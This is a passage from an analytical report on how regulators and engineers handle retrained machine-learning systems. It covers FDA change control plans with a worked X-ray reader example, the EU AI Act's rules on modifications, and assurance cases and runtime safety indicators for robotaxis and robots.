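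An authorised plan is binding, although the guidance is not. A device that departs from its plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can seize it or go to court to stop its sale.

### Changes that need a new submission

The FDA recommends that manufacturers seek advance approval for only a small number of specific changes that they can test. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and usually must also limit it to the patients and conditions the FDA approved it for. The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow these limits are.

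| Device | Allowed by its plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Fewer false alarms at similar sensitivity | Predicting that a patient will become unstable |
| Skin lesion software | Use on more smartphones with adequate cameras | Use with heat-sensing cameras, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator advice | Retraining for a group of patients at particular sites | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard |
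| Feeding tube X-ray reader | Higher sensitivity, more types of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the patient monitor example, the manufacturer retrains the model for better sensitivity and then notices that it can also predict instability. The retraining follows the plan, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer can't advertise the new ability without asking the FDA. In the ventilator example, the plan lists the change, but the manufacturer can't test it the way the plan said it would.

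### A plan for an X-ray reader

Suppose a device moves chest X-rays with a probable misplaced feeding tube to the front of a radiologist's queue. It flags 85% of misplaced tubes (its *sensitivity*) and correctly leaves 90% of well-placed ones alone (its *specificity*). The manufacturer wants to retrain it on X-rays from many hospitals. With invented figures, the plan could look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
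|---|---|
| Allowed change | Retrain on new X-rays to raise sensitivity to at least 90% |
| Training data | X-rays from 20 hospitals, with a record of each one's origin |
| Test data | 500 misplaced and 4,500 well-placed tubes from five other hospitals, closed to the developers |
| Correct answers | Three radiologists who don't see the device's output |
| Pass marks | Sensitivity of at least 90%, with its 95% interval above 85%, and specificity with its interval above 88% |
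| Rollback | Return to the previous version if checks in use find sensitivity below 85% |
| Notice to users | Release notes and new labelling with the version number and its test results |

The retrained model flags 455 of the 500 misplaced tubes (91%, with an interval of about 88% to 93%) and does not flag 4,030 of the 4,500 others (89.6%, with an interval of about 89% to 90%). It passes, and the manufacturer installs it in every hospital without contacting the FDA. If it had flagged only 440 misplaced tubes, the manufacturer would have had to record the failure and keep the old version.

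Most of these commitments follow the FDA's recommendations, including the use of different hospitals for testing. The FDA is less demanding about rollback and only asks whether the manufacturer will have a plan for it. It also asks whether users can opt out of an update. If they can, several versions could stay in use for years, and the manufacturer would have to monitor all of them.

The FDA wants each new version compared with both the original device and the latest release. The comparison with the original prevents a slow decline. If each release were allowed to be one percentage point worse than the last, the tenth could be ten points worse than the device the FDA examined, even though each release had passed its comparison with the previous one.

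The pass marks don't limit how many cases the new model can get wrong that the old one got right. The old model would have flagged about 425 of the 500 misplaced tubes, so the new one flags 30 more. It could have caught 30 that the old model missed and still flagged all the others, or caught 75 and missed 45 that the old model flagged. The FDA comes closest to addressing this problem when it asks whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data on the new model and tell users about clinically meaningful differences. Rerunning the data is easy for a model that reads X-rays, because the stored image is the same whichever model reads it.

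Test results are also less certain for small groups of patients. If 40 of the 500 misplaced tubes were in children and the model flagged 34, its sensitivity for children would be 85%, but the confidence interval would run from about 71% to 93%. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify high-risk groups for separate evaluation, but this does little good unless the test set contains enough patients from each group.

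Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence that a model has improved. Suppose a model that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If a manufacturer tests ten such models with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The FDA therefore asks how manufacturers will stop developers from learning about the test set through repeated use. After a failure, a manufacturer may test again only if it can show that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

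Manufacturers can also have a language model grade the candidates and pick the best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance sets no validation thresholds for such judges, and proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selects. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in devices (FDA, 2026) raises the question of how to evaluate an automated supervisor but does not specify what evidence is needed for a change the supervisor selects. Independent evaluation seems right to require, because a judge may share the model's blind spots, as Waymo's Critic might.

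Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung disease, has been updated under a plan approved in advance. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity endpoints as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data, and the manufacturer had to show that the new version was no worse than the old one in subgroups.

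### Federated training and local versions

The guidance doesn't mention federated learning, but it doesn't rule it out either. If hospitals train the X-ray reader together and the server freezes one model for all of them, the manufacturer can describe the training procedure in its protocol and test the resulting model on data from hospitals outside the group. The pass marks would work as before.

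The data rules are harder to meet. The FDA asks how a manufacturer will check data quality, trace a data problem to its source and prevent malicious additions or deletions. A manufacturer that never sees the X-rays would have to get each hospital to do these checks and keep records. Secure aggregation would make this even harder. A plan for federated training therefore seems plausible if hospitals accept audits, but less plausible with thousands of private owners.

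The FDA explicitly allows for local versions. It distinguishes global changes, which are the same on every device, from local changes, which depend on the hospital or patient. For local changes, the plan must explain which conditions justify a difference, and the labelling should describe the version the user has. It is hard to collect enough evidence for a local version. A hospital that takes 2,000 feeding tube X-rays a year, with 3% of tubes misplaced, would need more than eight years to collect 500 examples of misplaced tubes. Its local model would have to pass a much weaker test, or the manufacturer would have to limit local changes to something simple, such as the threshold for flagging an image.

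The FDA will even consider plans in which software installs changes automatically, and it suggests fixed boundaries for those changes. It weighs the device's risks and its own experience with such plans, and does not promise to accept them. This is still more permissive than EASA's ban on learning in service.

### How many devices have plans

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (17%) had plans, and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. The total to date is less certain. An undated item on the page of Medtech Insight's *International Regulators Issue Final Cybersecurity Guidance* puts it at around 107 devices. Some of these may not use AI, because the law also allows plans for devices without it. If all 107 did, they would be about 9% of the 1,247 AI devices that *Scaling medical device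 regulatory science using large language models* reports by mid-2025.

The FDA recommends that public summaries describe, except for trade secrets, the planned changes, the tests, the pass marks and how users will learn of updates. There is little evidence on how well manufacturers do this, but the summaries generally have large gaps. Of the 168 summaries from 2024, only 46% included any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and 15% included race or ethnicity. A hospital that doesn't know which patients the original model was tested on can't judge whether retraining has made it better suited to its own.

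There is also little public evidence on how often manufacturers update their models. A manufacturer records a change made under a plan in its own quality records and needs no new submission, so counts of FDA authorisations don't include it. *AEGIS*, which proposes a monitoring system for medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked after authorisation. It adds that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual decline in performance, which isn't a reportable event. Fibresolve shows that manufacturers can use these plans, but there isn't yet good evidence that the plans have made frequent retraining normal or safe.

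Other countries may also start approving changes in advance. In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document gives regulators principles for writing their own rules, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes a similar approach to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices. Before sale, such a system must pass a *conformity assessment*, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

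Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider specified them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. On-unit adaptation fits this wording well. Pooled retraining fits it less clearly, because each deployed model is frozen, but Article 3(23) excludes planned changes to any kind of system from the definition of substantial modification. A provider that plans its retraining can therefore avoid a new assessment even if Article 43(4) does not apply.

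*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. "Retraining on new data to improve accuracy" might be enough, though a plan that vague would let almost any release through, or assessors might want thresholds like those for the X-ray reader. The FDA's guidance is the most developed model for filling this gap. However, *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) notes that the United States leaves such decisions to agencies for each sector, while the EU sets rules for continual learning in one law for all high-risk uses.

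Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The X-ray reader could create such a loop. If radiologists look harder at flagged images, they will find more misplaced tubes among them, and retraining the model on their reports will reinforce its flagging pattern. The manufacturer could have radiologists reread a random sample of unflagged images. On a narrow reading, the duty wouldn't cover frozen releases, although the same bias reaches them through the training data.

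These rules don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate.

Cars and aircraft are largely outside this system. They already need approval under their own EU laws, and Article 2(2) exempts them from most of the Act to avoid a second assessment. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's technical requirements into account when it writes new vehicle and aviation rules. Those requirements include Article 15(4) but not Article 43(4). A duty to control feedback loops may therefore eventually apply to cars, but type approval law will still determine whether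 a retrained driving model needs a new approval.

### Whether such plans would suit cars and robots

The X-ray reader is unusually well suited to approval in advance. Misplaced tubes are common enough for a manufacturer to collect 500 examples before a release, and a radiologist still reads every image, so a missed flag usually means a delay. With a driverless car, no person checks each decision. Serious crashes are also too rare to measure before a release, so the pass marks in a driving plan would have to come from simulation, track tests and replayed logs.

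The changes are also hard to list. When Waymo altered how its cars predict other road users' intentions, the cars began to drive around stopped school buses. Even if a plan had listed "better prediction" and set a demanding test for it, the release might have passed. The FDA partly deals with this in its guidance by asking manufacturers to retest functions that a change might affect unintentionally. That is easier for software that reads X-rays, which has one function to retest, than for a car, which has to handle an open-ended list of situations. The school bus fault would have shown up only if somebody had thought to test a car that was already waiting behind a bus.

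A narrower plan could still work for cars. A maker could ask for advance permission to retrain how its cars recognize cones and closed lanes, keeping the same sensors and ODD. The maker would commit to a secret set of test scenarios, comparisons with the approved version and the latest one, a staged release and a rollback rule. The plan would settle in advance whether such an update needs an extension under UN Regulation 156. It would also keep a check on the finished model, which the Dutch proposal for audited AI management systems would drop. The plan would be much less useful for an end-to-end model, where retraining on cones can change the rest of the car's driving.

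Robots with short, repetitive tasks are closer to the X-ray reader. The phone-packing robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* clearly succeeded or failed on every attempt, so a factory could set a pass mark and test each release in a day or two while keeping people out of reach. Surgical robots are harder to classify. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, favours change control plans for moderate- and high-risk digital surgery because updates could otherwise wait too long for review. That is reasonable for software that labels structures in a video image, which developers can test on stored recordings. If the software moves the instrument, its actions change what the camera records next, so stored recordings have the same limits as a car's logs.

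## Assurance cases that can survive retraining

A change control plan lists the tests that a retrained model must pass. Engineers write an assurance case to explain why a model that passes them is safe enough to use. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the practice to British industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Reactors and oil platforms change slowly, but a learning fleet may get a new model every month, and each one can make part of the case false.

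### Claims, arguments and evidence

An assurance case starts from a top claim, such as "release 12 is acceptably safe for driverless service on these roads". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they can support each one directly with evidence, such as a test report or a proof. The argument explains why the smaller claims together justify the larger one. Engineers often draw the case as a diagram in *Goal Structuring Notation*, which also has boxes for context and assumptions. These boxes matter for a fleet because a claim holds only while its assumptions remain true.

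For a fleet that retrains, it helps to sort the claims by what could make them false:

- *Version claims* concern one release, for example that release 12 recognises closed lanes. A new release needs its own evidence.
- *Process claims* concern how the operator prepares every release. They survive retraining unless the operator changes the procedure or skips a step.
- *Limit claims* concern parts that retraining doesn't touch, such as a runtime monitor. They hold as long as their assumptions do.

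*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly recommends different reasoning for different claims about a changing system. Engineers can use deduction for update and rollback controls, comparison to show that a new version is as safe as the old one, and statistics for performance in use.

### One robotaxi release, before and after retraining

Suppose an operator wants to show that release 12 is acceptably safe on roads where its cars drive at up to 20 metres per second (72 km/h). To keep the case short, the operator covers only two hazards, entering a closed lane and hitting a stationary truck. The operator then retrains the perception model for release 13 and changes nothing else in the software.

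| Claim | Kind | Evidence for release 12 | For release 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The perception model recognises closed lanes | Version | Tests on labelled recordings | Rerun |
| Given a correct description of the scene, the planner stays out of closed lanes | Version | Simulation with perfect perception | Stands if the description keeps its format and meaning |
| The complete car wrongly enters a closed lane in at most 1 of 1,000 passes | Version | Full simulation, track tests, staged release | Rerun |
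| Measured distances to obstacles are wrong by less than 20 metres | Version | Comparison with surveyed distances | Rerun |
| With distances that accurate and working brakes, the emergency brake stops the car in time | Limit | Proof and brake tests | Stands |
| The operator checks every release for newly broken cases, releases it in stages and can roll it back | Process | Audit and release records | Procedure stands, but needs records for release 13 |
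| No car supplies more than five training recordings | Process | Code review and provenance records | Code review stands, but the new training set needs checking |

The proof about the emergency brake is still correct after retraining, but the operator can't use it to claim that release 13 will stop for a truck until the distance tests are complete.

The planner's own tests are also still valid, but they aren't enough. As in Waymo's school bus fault, an update to one part can make another part behave incorrectly, so the operator has to test the complete car again. Zheng and colleagues add that changing what passes between two parts can invalidate several later claims. For example, if the new perception model starts to report "temporary barrier" as a separate category, the planner may have no tested response to it.

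Engineers need a rule for deciding which evidence to keep. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) proposes one for systems described with formal models. If an analysis can determine whether the old evidence still holds, engineers use that analysis. If not, they check the property again, provided this takes little effort. If a new check would take a lot of effort, for example because it needs a physical test site, they mark the evidence as unknown. Such an analysis rarely exists for a retrained network, so most version claims need new tests. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests ranking the reopened claims by their importance for safety and the effort needed to get new evidence, then deciding whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

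### AMLAS, the York method for learned components

The claim that a perception model recognises closed lanes needs a case of its own. Researchers at the University of York developed a method for this called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its six stages with a camera system that detects stop signs:

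1. *Scope.* Engineers derive the detector's safety requirements from the hazards of the whole car. It must find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.
2. *Model requirements.* They translate these into a score that developers can measure, here a mean average precision of at least 0.90, which combines finding, classifying and locating signs. The model must also reach it in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or half-hidden signs.
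3. *Data.* They show that the data are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete enough, and keep a verification set away from the developers.
4. *Learning.* Developers record their design choices and test candidate models on a separate internal set.
5. *Verification.* The chosen model faces the verification set, which deliberately contains many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog.
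6. *Deployment.* Engineers test the model on the car's own computer, where a compressed version of the network may perform worse, and plan how to monitor it in use.

Each stage produces a section of the argument and the evidence for it. Paterson and colleagues apply the deployment stage again at every update.

The exact wording of a requirement also matters. If testers check the 95% as an average over all signs, a detector could pass by detecting 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the other one. The car can tolerate scattered misses because it sees each sign many times, but retraining could replace them with a few signs that it misses completely, without changing the score. The operator would need a separate limit on completely missed signs. False detections are also a problem at ten frames a second, because a 1% error rate means a false stop sign every ten seconds on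 average, so the car has to detect a sign in several frames before it brakes.

Researchers have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, a pedestrian emergency braking system and software that recommends doses for sepsis patients. Clinical use of a system that helps diagnose prostate cancer revealed a hazard that its designers hadn't identified. The software could detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so the team had to revisit the hazard analysis from the first stage. Even a frozen model can therefore need a new assurance case when people learn more about how it fails.

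AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled data before deployment, and it covers the component rather than the whole car. Paterson and colleagues also leave open how to define precise safety metrics, justify the data requirements and keep the evidence valid throughout a system's life.

### Transfer assurance

Repeating all six stages for every release would be slow and expensive. In *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023) propose reusing the parts of the old assurance case that a change doesn't affect. The idea comes from transfer learning, in which developers keep much of a trained network fixed and retrain only some of its layers.

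The process has three steps:

1. Engineers build the first case with AMLAS and look for assumptions that could become false in use. They design monitors for these. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that notices other voices.
2. When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess which parts of the case are affected. They may decide to restrict the system's use instead of retraining it.
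3. If they do retrain, they choose a method that leaves as much of the model and the case unchanged as possible. They then repeat only the affected AMLAS activities and update the monitors.

Some monitors can estimate errors without anyone labelling the images. British motorways rarely have 30 mph signs, so if a car's camera detects one while its GPS places the car on a motorway, the detection is probably false. The operator can count such detections and compare the rate with the limit in the assurance case. Roadworks with a 30 mph limit would distort the count, so the operator also needs to check the monitor's assumptions.

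For the update from release 12 to release 13, engineers could probably keep the scope and the model requirements. In the data stage, they could check only the new recordings and labels. But they would still have to repeat most of the learning, verification and deployment stages, which provide the direct evidence about the model. Freezing the early layers doesn't avoid repeating this work, because the retrained layers can still change the answer for any image. Certified limits on the update could, however, preserve some of the old results.

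Picardi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet have a strategy for repeating only part of the assurance work when a model learns in increments. They also offer no guidance on when to gather new data, relabel old data or restrict the system's use, and they consider only retraining done outside the deployed system. Transfer assurance is a sensible way to organise the work, but it doesn't yet provide a way to determine how much of the old evidence applies to a retrained model.

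### Recording the reasons for doubt

People who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence that supports it. *Assurance 2.0*, a framework by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, asks them to also record *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. They must either refute each defeater with evidence or accept it openly as a remaining risk. They must also justify each step in the argument with a *side claim*, for example that their list of requirements is complete.

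Suppose the robotaxi operator claims that its regression suite represents the lane closures its cars will meet. A reviewer objects that the suite consists of triggered uploads, so it contains few quiet errors. The operator can refute this objection by adding randomly selected passes. But after the next retraining, the cars may fail quietly in a new way, such as at a type of barrier that is rare in the sample. The record should state which release the refutation covers, so engineers know to check it again.

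In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They divide the assurance case into requirements, testing and the period after deployment, and then into 15 stages. For each stage, they examine the people, machines, methods, materials and working environment, and add a check on the evidence for each of these five. This gives at least 150 subcases before anyone adds doubts.

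In their example, Chen and colleagues treat fleet learning as a process claim. The operator documents how it combines data from its vehicles, and the supporting evidence is an audit against two standards, ISO/TS 5083 for automated driving and ISO 21434 for cybersecurity. They treat the procedure for updating the safety case the same way. An auditor could approve both procedures without learning whether any particular release drives safely. Chen and colleagues concede that their current checks are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence. Their published tables also contain no worked defeaters, so the study doesn't test the most distinctive part of Assurance 2.0.

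In AV2.0, a single neural network does all the driving tasks, which makes an assurance case harder to maintain. There is no separate planner whose test results could remain valid when perception changes, so every claim about how the network drives has to be reassessed after retraining.

### Measurements that can overturn a claim

Tests before release can't settle every claim, so an operator also needs a way to discover that one has become false. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli (2015) proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* that engineers keep evaluating a safety case while the system is in use. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this with the traditional view that an argument was invalid from the start if it has to change after operation begins. The traditional view makes sense for a design that stays the same, but operators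 of a learning fleet deliberately replace the design when they retrain it.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, uses *safety performance indicators*. In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024) explain that engineers mostly collect evidence before an assessment to support a claim, whereas they use an indicator to detect that a claim may be false. *Lagging* indicators directly measure harm or dangerous behaviour, such as crashes, near misses and traffic violations. *Leading* indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, may give an earlier warning. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the operator should respond, if necessary by grounding the fleet until engineers find the cause and correct the system or the argument.

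For the robotaxi, an indicator could test the claim that release 13 wrongly enters a closed lane in at most 1 of 1,000 passes. Each week, the operator has people check 2,000 randomly selected passes by cars running that release. If the true error rate is exactly 1 in 1,000, they should find about two errors. The operator sets the threshold at six.

| True error rate | Expected errors in 2,000 passes | Chance of reaching the threshold in a week |
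|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.7% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 10 | 93% |

At six errors, the operator keeps cars with release 13 away from known lane closures and treats the claim as unsupported until engineers have investigated. The operator could also return to release 12, if it did better. The indicator would quickly reveal a rate five times the limit, but a rate twice the limit has a 38% chance of going unnoticed for four weeks. A lower threshold would catch it sooner but cause more false alarms.

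The check also takes longer during a staged release. If 4,000 cars meet 100,000 lane closures a month, 100 trial cars meet only 2,500, so collecting 2,000 passes takes about 24 days. The operator must also count passes separately for each release.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that a safety argument should never be invalid after deployment, and that indicators should prompt changes before the risk becomes unreasonable. The operator would therefore have to set the limit in its claim well below the error rate it considers intolerable, to leave time to act.

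An indicator can also adjust confidence in a claim gradually. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd and Heinemann, 2026) tested this in simulation with a learned detector for construction cones. Its rule raises confidence when the indicators show no violations and promptly lowers it when one occurs. Herd and Heinemann chose this quick response over an exact Bayesian calculation. An operator that replaced the detector would have to decide how much of the old confidence to keep, which is the same problem as carrying miles over from an old release.

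Weak evidence before release is unacceptable even with indicators in place. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting low initial safety goals on the assumption that later updates will fix the bugs. A company with a fast learning loop is especially tempted to do this because it can fix many faults quickly.

### What operators publish

Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, published the structure of its safety case in 2021, though not the evidence behind it. One of its five main claims is that the vehicle is continuously improving, which Aurora supports by finding and resolving safety issues. This claim is about process, and it could be true of a release that fixes ten known faults and introduces a new one.

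*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo tests a candidate release before starting driverless service in a new ODD. Waymo runs the software through a set of simulated scenarios, measures collisions and serious injuries, and compares the results with its acceptance criteria. It also compares simulated results with track tests of the same software. After deployment, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it monitors whether the cars meet the metrics on which it based its approval. *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* describes a newer addition, the Case Credibility Assessment, in which Waymo examines whether its claims, arguments and evidence are credible.

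*Showcasing Automated Vehicle Prototypes* (2024) notes that Waymo describes checks on each software change but doesn't publish its release documents. Outsiders therefore can't see which claims Waymo re-examines when it updates the software. In the school bus episode, these documents could have shown whether the safety case claimed that the vehicle would stay stopped behind a bus, and whether anyone retested that claim after the predictions changed.

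### Objections and replies

The best-known objection, which the MIT safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made for years, is that assurance cases encourage *confirmation bias* because their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. The standard example is the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that its safety case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool", as Hawkins reports. But he also concluded that a properly prepared case would have prevented the loss, so his criticism applies more to that safety case than to the method.

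Hawkins's reply is to have engineers develop one level of the argument, look for challenges to it and deal with them before they continue to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the result. Hawkins also separates arguments about how the system controls its hazards from arguments about why the evidence is trustworthy, since mixing the two makes a case long and hard to follow. These are improvements, but a team that wants to release on schedule can still choose challenges it knows how to answer. Independent review is the stronger protection, especially if the reviewer can delay a release.

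A second objection is that evidence can go out of date faster than people can review it. If retraining reopens 40 of the 150 subcases in a case like Wayve's, and each takes half a day to review, one reviewer needs 20 working days. That reviewer could barely keep up with monthly releases, and weekly releases would need four reviewers. A modular case reduces this work. *Design-time Specification of DMSC in Support of Run-Time Safety Assessment* combines separate but connected modules with runtime checks on design assumptions. Wagner and Carlan recommend software that finds the claims affected by a change. Both approaches help only if the product also has separate parts, which an end-to-end driving model lacks.

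Automated systems can generate evidence that nobody reads. Wagner and Carlan want assurance cases to link automatically to the latest version of each test result. A claim that an engineer approved for release 12 could then display a pass for release 13 without anyone considering whether the test still suits the new model. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, documenting and controlling machine learning in use. Relatively few evaluated the tools in realistic production settings, and the tools rarely connected measurements from operation with the people responsible for acting on them.

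In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins raise the possibility that safety cases work partly because writing one by hand forces engineers to understand their system. If so, automating the writing could remove much of the benefit. A reasonable division of work is to let software rerun tests and block releases that fail, but require a named person to approve each changed claim and explain why its evidence is still relevant.

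The hardest objection to answer is that little public evidence shows safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues, who support the method, call the evidence for its value poor. It consists largely of literature reviews, interviews and accounts of successful projects. They reply that most other safety activities lack such proof too, so the useful question is whether safety cases work better than alternatives such as detailed rules for each type of product. That is hard to test because companies rarely share their cases and are unlikely to develop the same aircraft twice to compare two methods.

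A learning fleet could provide better evidence, because its operator makes many releases and measures what happens after each. *Continuous Learning Approach to Safety Engineering* proposes tracing safety cases through engineering practices to outcomes. An operator could, for example, record its confidence in each claim before release and count how many turn out to be false. If it had 95% confidence in each of 200 claims, about 10 should be false, and 40 false claims would show that it was overconfident. This would work for claims about lane closures or hard braking, which operators can measure within weeks, but not for claims about deaths.

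### Three kinds of learning fleet

How far an operator can support a case today depends mainly on whether there is a fixed version to test.

| Pattern | Feasibility | Main evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen releases from pooled retraining | Feasible now if failures do limited harm or fixed limits contain them, but difficult for driverless cars | Rates of rare, serious failures for each release, and a proven way to reuse old evidence |
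| Federated rounds that end in a tested, frozen release | Feasible under the same conditions if the operator can also check the units and their data | Direct evidence about the training data, and assurance that the model has no backdoor |
| Unrestricted on-unit adaptation | Not feasible for driving | Evidence about the model that each unit is actually using |

If the operator freezes each release, it can test the exact version it will install and keep an assurance case for that version. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends targeted regression tests for minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects its core behaviour. For driverless cars, the claim about deaths is still the weakest part of the case, because the cars don't drive far enough on any monthly release to support it directly.

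A federated model can go through the same tests once the server freezes it. The data stage of AMLAS is the difficult part, because the operator can't inspect the recordings to show that they are relevant, accurate and complete. Robust aggregation limits how much a few units can influence the model, but it doesn't show that the honest units recorded the right things. The operator therefore needs its own large set of trusted test data.

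If each car can adapt its own model without restriction, the operator could require every new model to pass a test before the car uses it, but this would amount to a separate release for each car, with evidence that applies to that car alone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that learning from field data can improve performance while weakening constraints that engineers already validated. Without tests of each new model, the assurance case would have to rest on claims about process and limits, and no known set of limits covers everything a car must do in traffic.

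Narrower forms of adaptation are more promising. For instance, a car could learn how strongly its own brakes respond and use the result only to brake earlier than the proven minimum distance requires. The proof would then cover every value the car could learn, as long as its brakes met the assumed minimum strength.
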